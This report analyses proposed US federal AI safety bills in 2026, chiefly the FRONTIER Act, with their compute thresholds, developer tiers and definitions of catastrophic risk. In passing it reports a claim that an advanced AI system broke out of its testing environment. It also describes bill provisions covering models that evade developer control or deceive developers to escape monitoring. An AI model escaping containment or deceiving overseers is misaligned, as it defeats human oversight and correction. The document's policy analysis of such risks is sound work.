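# Drafting a Federal AI Safety Law: Covered Systems, Catastrophic Harm and the Enforcing Agency

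## What a federal AI safety law must define, and the bills before Congress

A US federal AI safety law would place binding duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, with the aim of preventing deaths and damage on a very large scale. As of December 5, 2026, no comprehensive law of this kind is in force. Members of Congress have published several competing texts since June, and California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. The leading federal texts would all put a regulator in the Department of Commerce, have someone other than the developer examine its safety measures, and let the government stop a model that it finds dangerous enough. The difficulty is in defining when these provisions apply.

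Congress has to define in advance which systems the law covers, which harms it is meant to prevent and which officials will enforce it. Those definitions hold until Congress amends the law or an agency uses whatever latitude the law allows, while AI models change within months. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced one of the main bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23, 2026. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin (R-IN) said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which a commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *Congress moves at tech pace*,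 called fast for Congress on any subject.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, a rival draft, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, calls this delay the draft's biggest problem. The office names in a draft can also go out of date. A June 2026 draft, described in a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, into law. By November 17, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) listed the office as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name after the U.S. AI Safety Institute and CAISI.

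### How the parts of a statute depend on one another

An AI safety law needs to define which systems and harms it covers, set duties, designate an agency to enforce them and provide sanctions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, does all of this, and its definitions show how much each part depends on the others.

The coverage clause decides which systems and companies fall under the law. The FRONTIER Act covers "frontier models", which must meet two conditions. First, the model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind general-purpose chatbots fit this definition, but a model built only to read chest X-rays would not. Second, the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, must be more than 10^26. Training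 adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. The count includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized body of data. A company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and the bill puts heavier duties on developers that also meet revenue and spending tests.

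A coverage clause can be over-inclusive, covering systems that do not pose the risk, such as a very large general model with no useful knowledge of weapons or hacking. It can also be under-inclusive, missing systems that do pose it, such as a model trained with slightly less computing power that is very good at breaking into networks. The FRONTIER Act requires its regulator to avoid both errors by setting thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If the threshold is a single number, lowering it covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

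The harm clause defines "catastrophic risk". Under the July text this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The size of the harm is not enough by itself, because the harm must also come about in one of the ways on a list:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
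- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. The very largest developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses to judge a developer's safety measures.

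Congress leaves much of the detail to the agency, within limits that the statute sets, which lawyers call delegation. The agency usually supplies that detail through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and gives that official 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. The sanctions include civil penalties and the emergency order, by which the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model.

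Nearly all of these provisions depend on the harm clause. The bill defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. An IVO assesses whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The regulator adjusts the coverage thresholds based on which models present catastrophic risk. The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

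Suppose a power company uses a frontier model to plan the switching of its grid. Testers discover a flaw that will probably cause a long midwinter blackout, and they expect hundreds of people to die. The company's engineers approve every step, nobody is building a weapon, the model does nothing that would be a crime if a person did it, and it stays under its user's control. Section 8 of the bill gives the Secretary broad power to suspend all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. Yet the Secretary could not issue an emergency order here, because the expected deaths would not come about in any of the ways the bill lists. A drafter may want that result, since utility regulators and courts already deal with such failures and a stop order can do a company great damage. However, the limit appears only in the definitions, fifty pages before section 8, so someone who read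 section 8 alone would miss it.

The connections can also fail because of drafting errors. The introduced text numbers its definitions from (1) to (22), but section 3 authorizes the Under Secretary to raise the computing threshold "specified in subsection (l) of section 2", and section 2 has no subsection (l). Because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, the reference is presumably to the twelfth definition, that of a frontier model, and a court would probably read it that way. The definition of a frontier developer contains the same error, so for now, which companies the act covers depends on readers being willing to correct it.

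### The texts of 2026

Much of the federal wording comes from state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill lists three closely related state statutes: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May 2026, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported. The California and New York laws used the terms "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" before the federal texts did.

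On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered frontier models as well as workforce training, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports the sponsors' argument that policy for such a transformative technology will last only if both parties write it. The draft also proposed a three-year preemption of state rules aimed at AI model development, meaning that federal law would displace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

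Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies several differences between the draft's definitions and those in the state laws. The draft included a revenue test in its basic definition of a frontier developer, while the state laws apply one only to large developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to arise from a single incident. Its list of critical safety incidents omitted cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The FRONTIER Act, which reworked the Commerce Department portions of the draft, adopted the states' position on all three points. Removing the revenue test from the basic definition and adding deception widened the bill's scope, while the single-incident requirement narrowed it.

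The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far. The group endorsed the July bill as the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Other members of Congress proposed different approaches. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models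 and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting. The most far-reaching bill came from Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT). It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

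On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Hashim's verdict is partisan, coming from a supporter of strong regulation, but the terms The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* support the comparison with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would make that finding first, and the developer could challenge it afterwards.

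On November 19, Trahan published a revision of the FRONTIER Act, so the name has since referred to two different texts. Obernolte is not formally on the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking. The same day, Reps. Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs described as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft followed on December 2, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Sen. Adam Schiff (D-CA) announced the MONITOR Act a day later.

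Hashim and colleagues compare these last three. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ on who does the testing and what a developer must obtain before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards. The other two rely on IVOs. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would put the Trump administration's current practice into statute. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

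| Text | Sponsor | Date (2026) | Status | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | June 4 | Discussion draft; frontier provisions reworked as the FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, licensed assessors, three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | July 23 | Introduced; referred to House committees | Tiered duties, IVOs, emergency orders |
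| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | July 23 | Introduced | Developers must be able to shut systems down |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not yet introduced | September | Under negotiation when reported | Duty of care, power to block models |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders | September 23 | Introduced | Prohibition and a new Cabinet department |
| Anthropic's draft | None in Congress | October 16 | Leaked | Unlicensed evaluators, blocking through a court |
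| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | November 19 | Published without Obernolte | IVOs, no binding federal standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | November 19 (outline), December 2 (text) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators and safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | December 3 | Announced for introduction | License required before release |

### Where the bills stand

None of these texts has become law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on H.R. 9925 after July 23, when it was introduced and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on August 3, had one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In their article of December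 4, Hashim and colleagues still treated the passage of any frontier bill as an open question.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not enacted lapses that day. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Democrats will then control both chambers. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats against 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats against 44, with a few seats missing from the tally. It expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Those majorities are large enough to decide which text the committees take up, but a bill will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that normally end debate in the Senate, or the two-thirds in each chamber that would override a presidential veto. Of the three texts that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican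 sponsor.

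## Covering models by the computing power used to train them

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives sets the threshold for a frontier model at "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers with a fractional part. Because the bill includes both, a developer cannot keep operations out of the count by switching from one kind to the other. The bill also counts an operation on short, imprecise numbers the same as one on long, precise numbers, although the former takes less time and electricity.

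The discussion below relies on the wording of the July bill because Trahan released the November revision as a summary, with the full text to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service.

### Counting the operations

Developers do not tally operations one at a time. They use an approximation:

C = 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token in training takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

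Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure listed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power used to train AI models.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations to train, which is 4 percent below the 10^26 threshold. The developer might then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. If that stage takes 5 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, because the bill's count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification the developer applies".

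The bill does not say whether the total in this example should include the computing used to write attempts during reinforcement learning, which the model must do before it can learn from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, on top of the six for training, so if the developer trains on everything the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the computing in this stage. Without that quarter, the total falls to 9.975 × 10^25, again just under the threshold. The better reading is that the writing counts, since there is no reinforcement learning without it.

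Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has written, raises the same problem. A developer might use a great deal of computing power to have one model write textbooks for training the next. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward a model's computing total. The FRONTIER Act does not address it, so a developer could argue that producing data is not part of a training run.

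The phrase "substantial modification" also causes problems. The FRONTIER Act takes its counting rule from California's SB 53 but replaces "material modifications" with this term, which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes may use almost no computing power. The definition also applies only to frontier models, but the count is meant to determine whether a model is one. A court could avoid this circularity by giving the words their ordinary meaning, but Congress could do so more easily by returning to California's wording.

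The July bill also differs from California's SB 53, in a smaller way, on when coverage starts. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes one that "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The July bill drops those words and covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. On the first day of a training run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations, however, the model has not yet used 10^26 operations. The clause makes sense only if the developer's plan counts, so the bill would be clearer if it mentioned the plan.

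### Where 10^26 came from

A threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than that amount. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the best-known large model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both were meant to apply only until the department wrote its own technical conditions, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 before anything lasting had replaced them.

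Later rules and bills kept the larger figure, 10^26. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, used it to define "controlled models", according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. California put it into SB 53 in September 2025. A federal bill from the same period, which would give the Energy Department the main role, also used it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Any new definition under that bill would require a joint resolution of Congress. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 used the same threshold as the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, and the FRONTIER Act kept it in July.

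The FRONTIER Act leaves out the 2023 order's lower threshold for biology models. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Evo 2, a large 2025 model of DNA sequences with 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion training tokens, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations by the formula. That is well above the 2023 order's threshold for biology models but only about one-fiftieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill might not cover a model like Evo 2 at any size, because it applies only to models designed for generality of output.

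The European Union chose a threshold of 10^25, ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act instead makes its threshold part of the definition, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by showing that the model is harmless, nor can the Secretary of Commerce add a dangerous model below it.

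### The case for compute, and how well it holds

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defense of the approach, argues that training compute is the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because regulators can quantify it, learn it early, check it from outside and expect it to correlate with capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar case. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small developers.

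Developers can measure training compute because they know how many parameters and tokens they used, and they can check the result against their chips' running time. Outsiders have much less information. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 operations, it rates nine estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to performance and finds the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

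Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. That is accurate enough for research but not for deciding which models a law covers. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable, so an outsider could not tell whether it is a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone build a biological weapon, and so released it in May 2025 with its stricter class of safeguards.

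A regulator with access to company records would not need to guess how much computing power was used to train a model. But under the July bill, only large frontier developers must register with the Under Secretary, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Whether the agency hears from a smaller company depends on that company's own calculation of the computing power it used.

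A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training, so it can calculate months ahead whether the run will exceed the threshold. This is the strongest argument for using compute in a law that covers development and internal use as well as release, since a test at release would come too late for the first two.

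The weakness of a training threshold is that a model's performance can improve after training without adding to the count. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can do better on hard tasks when they use more computing per answer, but that computing does not count toward the 10^26 threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations stays outside the act whether it answers in a second or works on a network intrusion for a week. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that rapid growth in this use of computing would derail governance by training thresholds. Ord considers the effect of extra computing during training more ambiguous, and the FRONTIER Act at least counts that computing by including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI treats the problem as serious enough that it does not estimate reasoning models' training compute from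 their scores.

The computing power used to train a model is related to the cost of training it, but only loosely. An Nvidia H100 chip, common in training clusters since 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few universities or young companies could pay that. But when Epoch AI estimated the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a reported cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, its range ran from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, nearly a factor of ten. The price of an operation also falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests exempt such developers from its heavier duties.

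The case for a compute threshold depends on the correlation between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's estimation method is good evidence that this correlation exists, because it can recover a model's training compute from its test scores to within a factor of about two. To get that result, however, Epoch AI left out reasoning models and fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer models get more performance out of each operation. The relation therefore holds best among models of the same kind and period, but a statute has to apply the same threshold to models made years apart.

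*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. If that pace held, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using only 1.25 × 10^25. At the slow end of the interval, the developer would need about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is still well below the threshold.

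There are two reasons to be cautious about that rate. The evaluations measured how well models predict text from standard collections, which is a different skill from breaking into computer networks. And Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain came from replacing an older neural network design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Developers using modest amounts of compute may therefore have gained less than the average suggests. A fixed compute threshold would still become outdated over five or ten years, but both points make it hard to say how quickly.

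Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, weakens the correlation further. The student model gains some of what the teacher learned without repeating the teacher's training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original model, and the fine-tuning added only a tiny fraction of that. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the teacher's compute. Epoch AI's notes suggest that the issue already matters to people interpreting compute figures, since its entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet records an assurance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no larger model was involved in the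 training.

R1 shows that a strong model can fall far below the US threshold. DeepSeek built it by further training V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters that was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, and the later reinforcement learning added only a small fraction. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models on sale, on many tests of mathematics and programming. It used a thirtieth of the compute that would make it a frontier model, and it would also have escaped the European presumption. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used half the US threshold, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

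### How many models cross the line

Rising investment pushes more models over a fixed threshold, even though efficiency gains let some capable models stay below it. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might be. Only two, Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first on the list to pass that level.

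Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above each threshold in future years. It first estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run, based on investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below that maximum as they were in the past, and counts those above each threshold. Of its three paths, the median has compute for the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, and the other two represent plausible extremes.

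| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models within a tenth of the largest run, in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The projection was for about ten models to exceed 10^26 by 2026. Two known cases in mid-2025 are compatible with that, but they are a weak check because eight of the models on Epoch AI's list have no training compute figure. Some of those, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could well be above 10^26. The January 2027 forecast will be hard to check for the same reason unless developers disclose more.

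*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the same historical data to model how future releases will be distributed by training compute. It projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly three to nine times the number on the mid-2025 list. The assumption most likely to fail in both forecasts is that spending on training will keep growing roughly as it has recently.

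A regulator would probably oversee more models than these counts suggest. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything later trained from it as one model, so R1 and V3 are a single entry. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute of the original run toward each fine-tuned version, so every version of a 10^26 model is above the threshold. Epoch AI also leaves out unannounced models, while the bill covers internal use.

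As the last column of the table suggests, Congress could instead define a frontier model relative to the largest known training run, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. On the median path, this would cover 11 models in 2030 instead of 235. The number would stay manageable, but the threshold would rise whenever a company trained a new largest model. An older model could then fall outside the law without becoming any safer, and its developer would need to know a rival's training compute to work out its own duties.

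### Compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They would use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, then choose safeguards based on tests and risk assessments. The disagreement is over whether compute tracks risk well enough to serve as that filter.

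Training compute is a good enough test where the main concern is covering too many models. Suppose a company trains a video generator with 2 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI already lists three video models above 10^25. A court might doubt that a video generator is adaptable to a wide enough range of tasks to be a foundation model, but suppose it decides that this one is. If the company is below the revenue and spending tests, it owes only incident reports and a transparency report when it deploys the model. That is a tolerable burden to impose by mistake on a company that has spent about $280 million on training, at the prices used above. This argument weakens as the duties get heavier, and a statute that required a license for every model above 10^26 could not rely on it.

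The reply fails for models below the computing threshold, because they never reach the later tests that could correct their exclusion. If researchers showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations gave reliable, unpublished help with a nerve agent, its developer would owe no incident report under the July bill, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order, because both provisions apply only to frontier models. Defenders of the threshold can answer that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the largest models, so the covered developers will give society warning before smaller models catch up. That is plausible and a good reason to watch the largest models closely, but the warning would not give the government any power over the smaller models.

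A law that covers models by training compute therefore needs either a threshold low enough to include nearly every dangerous model or another way to cover those below it. The European law has the latter. The July bill has neither, and it lets the Under Secretary only raise the threshold, which *Congress moves at tech pace* says is the wrong direction. There is a case for raising it, since a growing number of models exceed it, but also for lowering it, since reaching a given capability takes less and less compute.

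If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the act would have covered all 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list but still missed R1. To cover R1 by compute alone, Congress would have to set the threshold near 3 × 10^24, which would also cover Qwen-2.5 72B and many other models that no one has claimed are dangerous.

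## Covering companies by revenue and spending

A law can also cover dangerous models by regulating the companies that build them. If the duties fall on every company that spends heavily on AI, the regulator does not need to know how much computing power went into any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that Congress should start with this approach. They propose covering developers based on characteristics such as annual spending on AI research or computing, with rules about particular models playing a smaller role.

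### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, but they object to training compute because it tracks only one way of improving models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company could have covered the model without amendment.

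Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved checkpoint, so a statute has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If models come to learn continuously while in use, the statute must define where training ends. And if a covered model discovers a design that lets its developer train an equally capable successor with far less compute, someone must decide whether the successor is also covered. They worry that each of these questions has several reasonable answers, that different states may choose different ones, and that developers will have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

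Some risks do not come from any particular model. A spy can steal a company's algorithmic secrets, or an employee can sabotage the systems that keep its work safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that nobody yet agrees which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them. They think the main purpose of regulation for now is perhaps to help the government find out. A regulator that oversees the whole company can do that better than one that waits for a model to meet a definition. US law already regulates banks and insurers as firms, partly because their products change quickly.

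A spending test should also become outdated more slowly than a compute test. Companies competing at the frontier put their money into whatever currently improves their models, such as larger training runs, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and total spending includes all of it. Compute rules are more vulnerable to changes in method. According to Caputo (2025), regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs while developers were scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but there is growing evidence that this period is ending.

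One reply is that a compute threshold already serves much of the purpose of a company test. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that frontier training is so expensive that such a threshold leaves out small developers. A late amendment to SB 1047 tried to keep them exempt as computing gets cheaper by limiting the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in computing.

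The law would also have to define spending. A data center may train models at night and serve customers by day, an investor may supply computing instead of cash, and a company may pay its researchers largely in shares. This is less of a problem than it seems, because accountants already divide shared costs, and the companies that matter most are likely to be well above any threshold. More generally, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments on a California report that most characteristics laws measure are continuous, so nothing changes abruptly at any particular number, but governments use thresholds anyway.

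The more serious problem is that a small developer could build a dangerous model. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million in chip rental. That figure leaves out research and staff, but even a company that spent a hundred times as much would be well short of $1 billion. A spending test misses cheap, capable models much as a compute test does. This gap is tolerable for Ball and Ramakrishnan's main purpose, which is to learn about the risks from the five to ten US companies at the frontier, but much less tolerable for a power to stop a model in an emergency.

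### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte said the bill focuses "oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The July text tests for both. A company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 line. Its revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, combined with those of its affiliates, then determine what further obligations it has.

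| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report on deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; comply with emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year; hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with it; report on catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months; register, name major owners and pay a fee |
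| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months; answer its recommendations within 14 days; publish redacted reports; undergo extra assessments when the Under Secretary requires them |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer pays for both an auditor, who checks whether it followed its framework, and an IVO, which judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill recalculates the 36-month period on the first day of each month. After the act's initial deadlines pass, a company that moves up a tier has 90 days to meet the main new duties.

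This arrangement follows only part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no obligations under the bill if each of its models stayed below 10^26 operations. Even a very large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could remain outside it. The company tests spare smaller developers some costs, but they do not extend the bill to anything the compute threshold excludes. The bill comes closer to entity-based regulation by having IVOs examine a company's governance and its internal use of models.

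The lowest tier also requires less than it appears to. A transparency report must include each assessment of catastrophic risk "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but developers in this tier do not need to have a framework. A developer could comply by publishing a report that lists the model's languages and intended uses but omits any mention of weapons or hacking. Congress could fix this by requiring the report to include any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer has made.

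### Laboratories without revenue

California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 also used a $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easy to check, but a company can build something dangerous before it sells any AI. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without putting a product on sale. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model, SB 53 would require transparency and incident reports from it but no safety framework. The June draft would not have covered the laboratory at all, because the revenue test was part of its basic definition.

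The July text narrows this gap. It removes the revenue test from the lowest tier, so a laboratory with no sales must report incidents and the Secretary of Commerce can order it to stop. For the large tier, it lowers the revenue requirement to $50 million over three years, about one-thirtieth of California's on an annual basis, and uses the spending test to keep out small companies. A laboratory with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the bill but not in California, where its annual revenue would be far too low.

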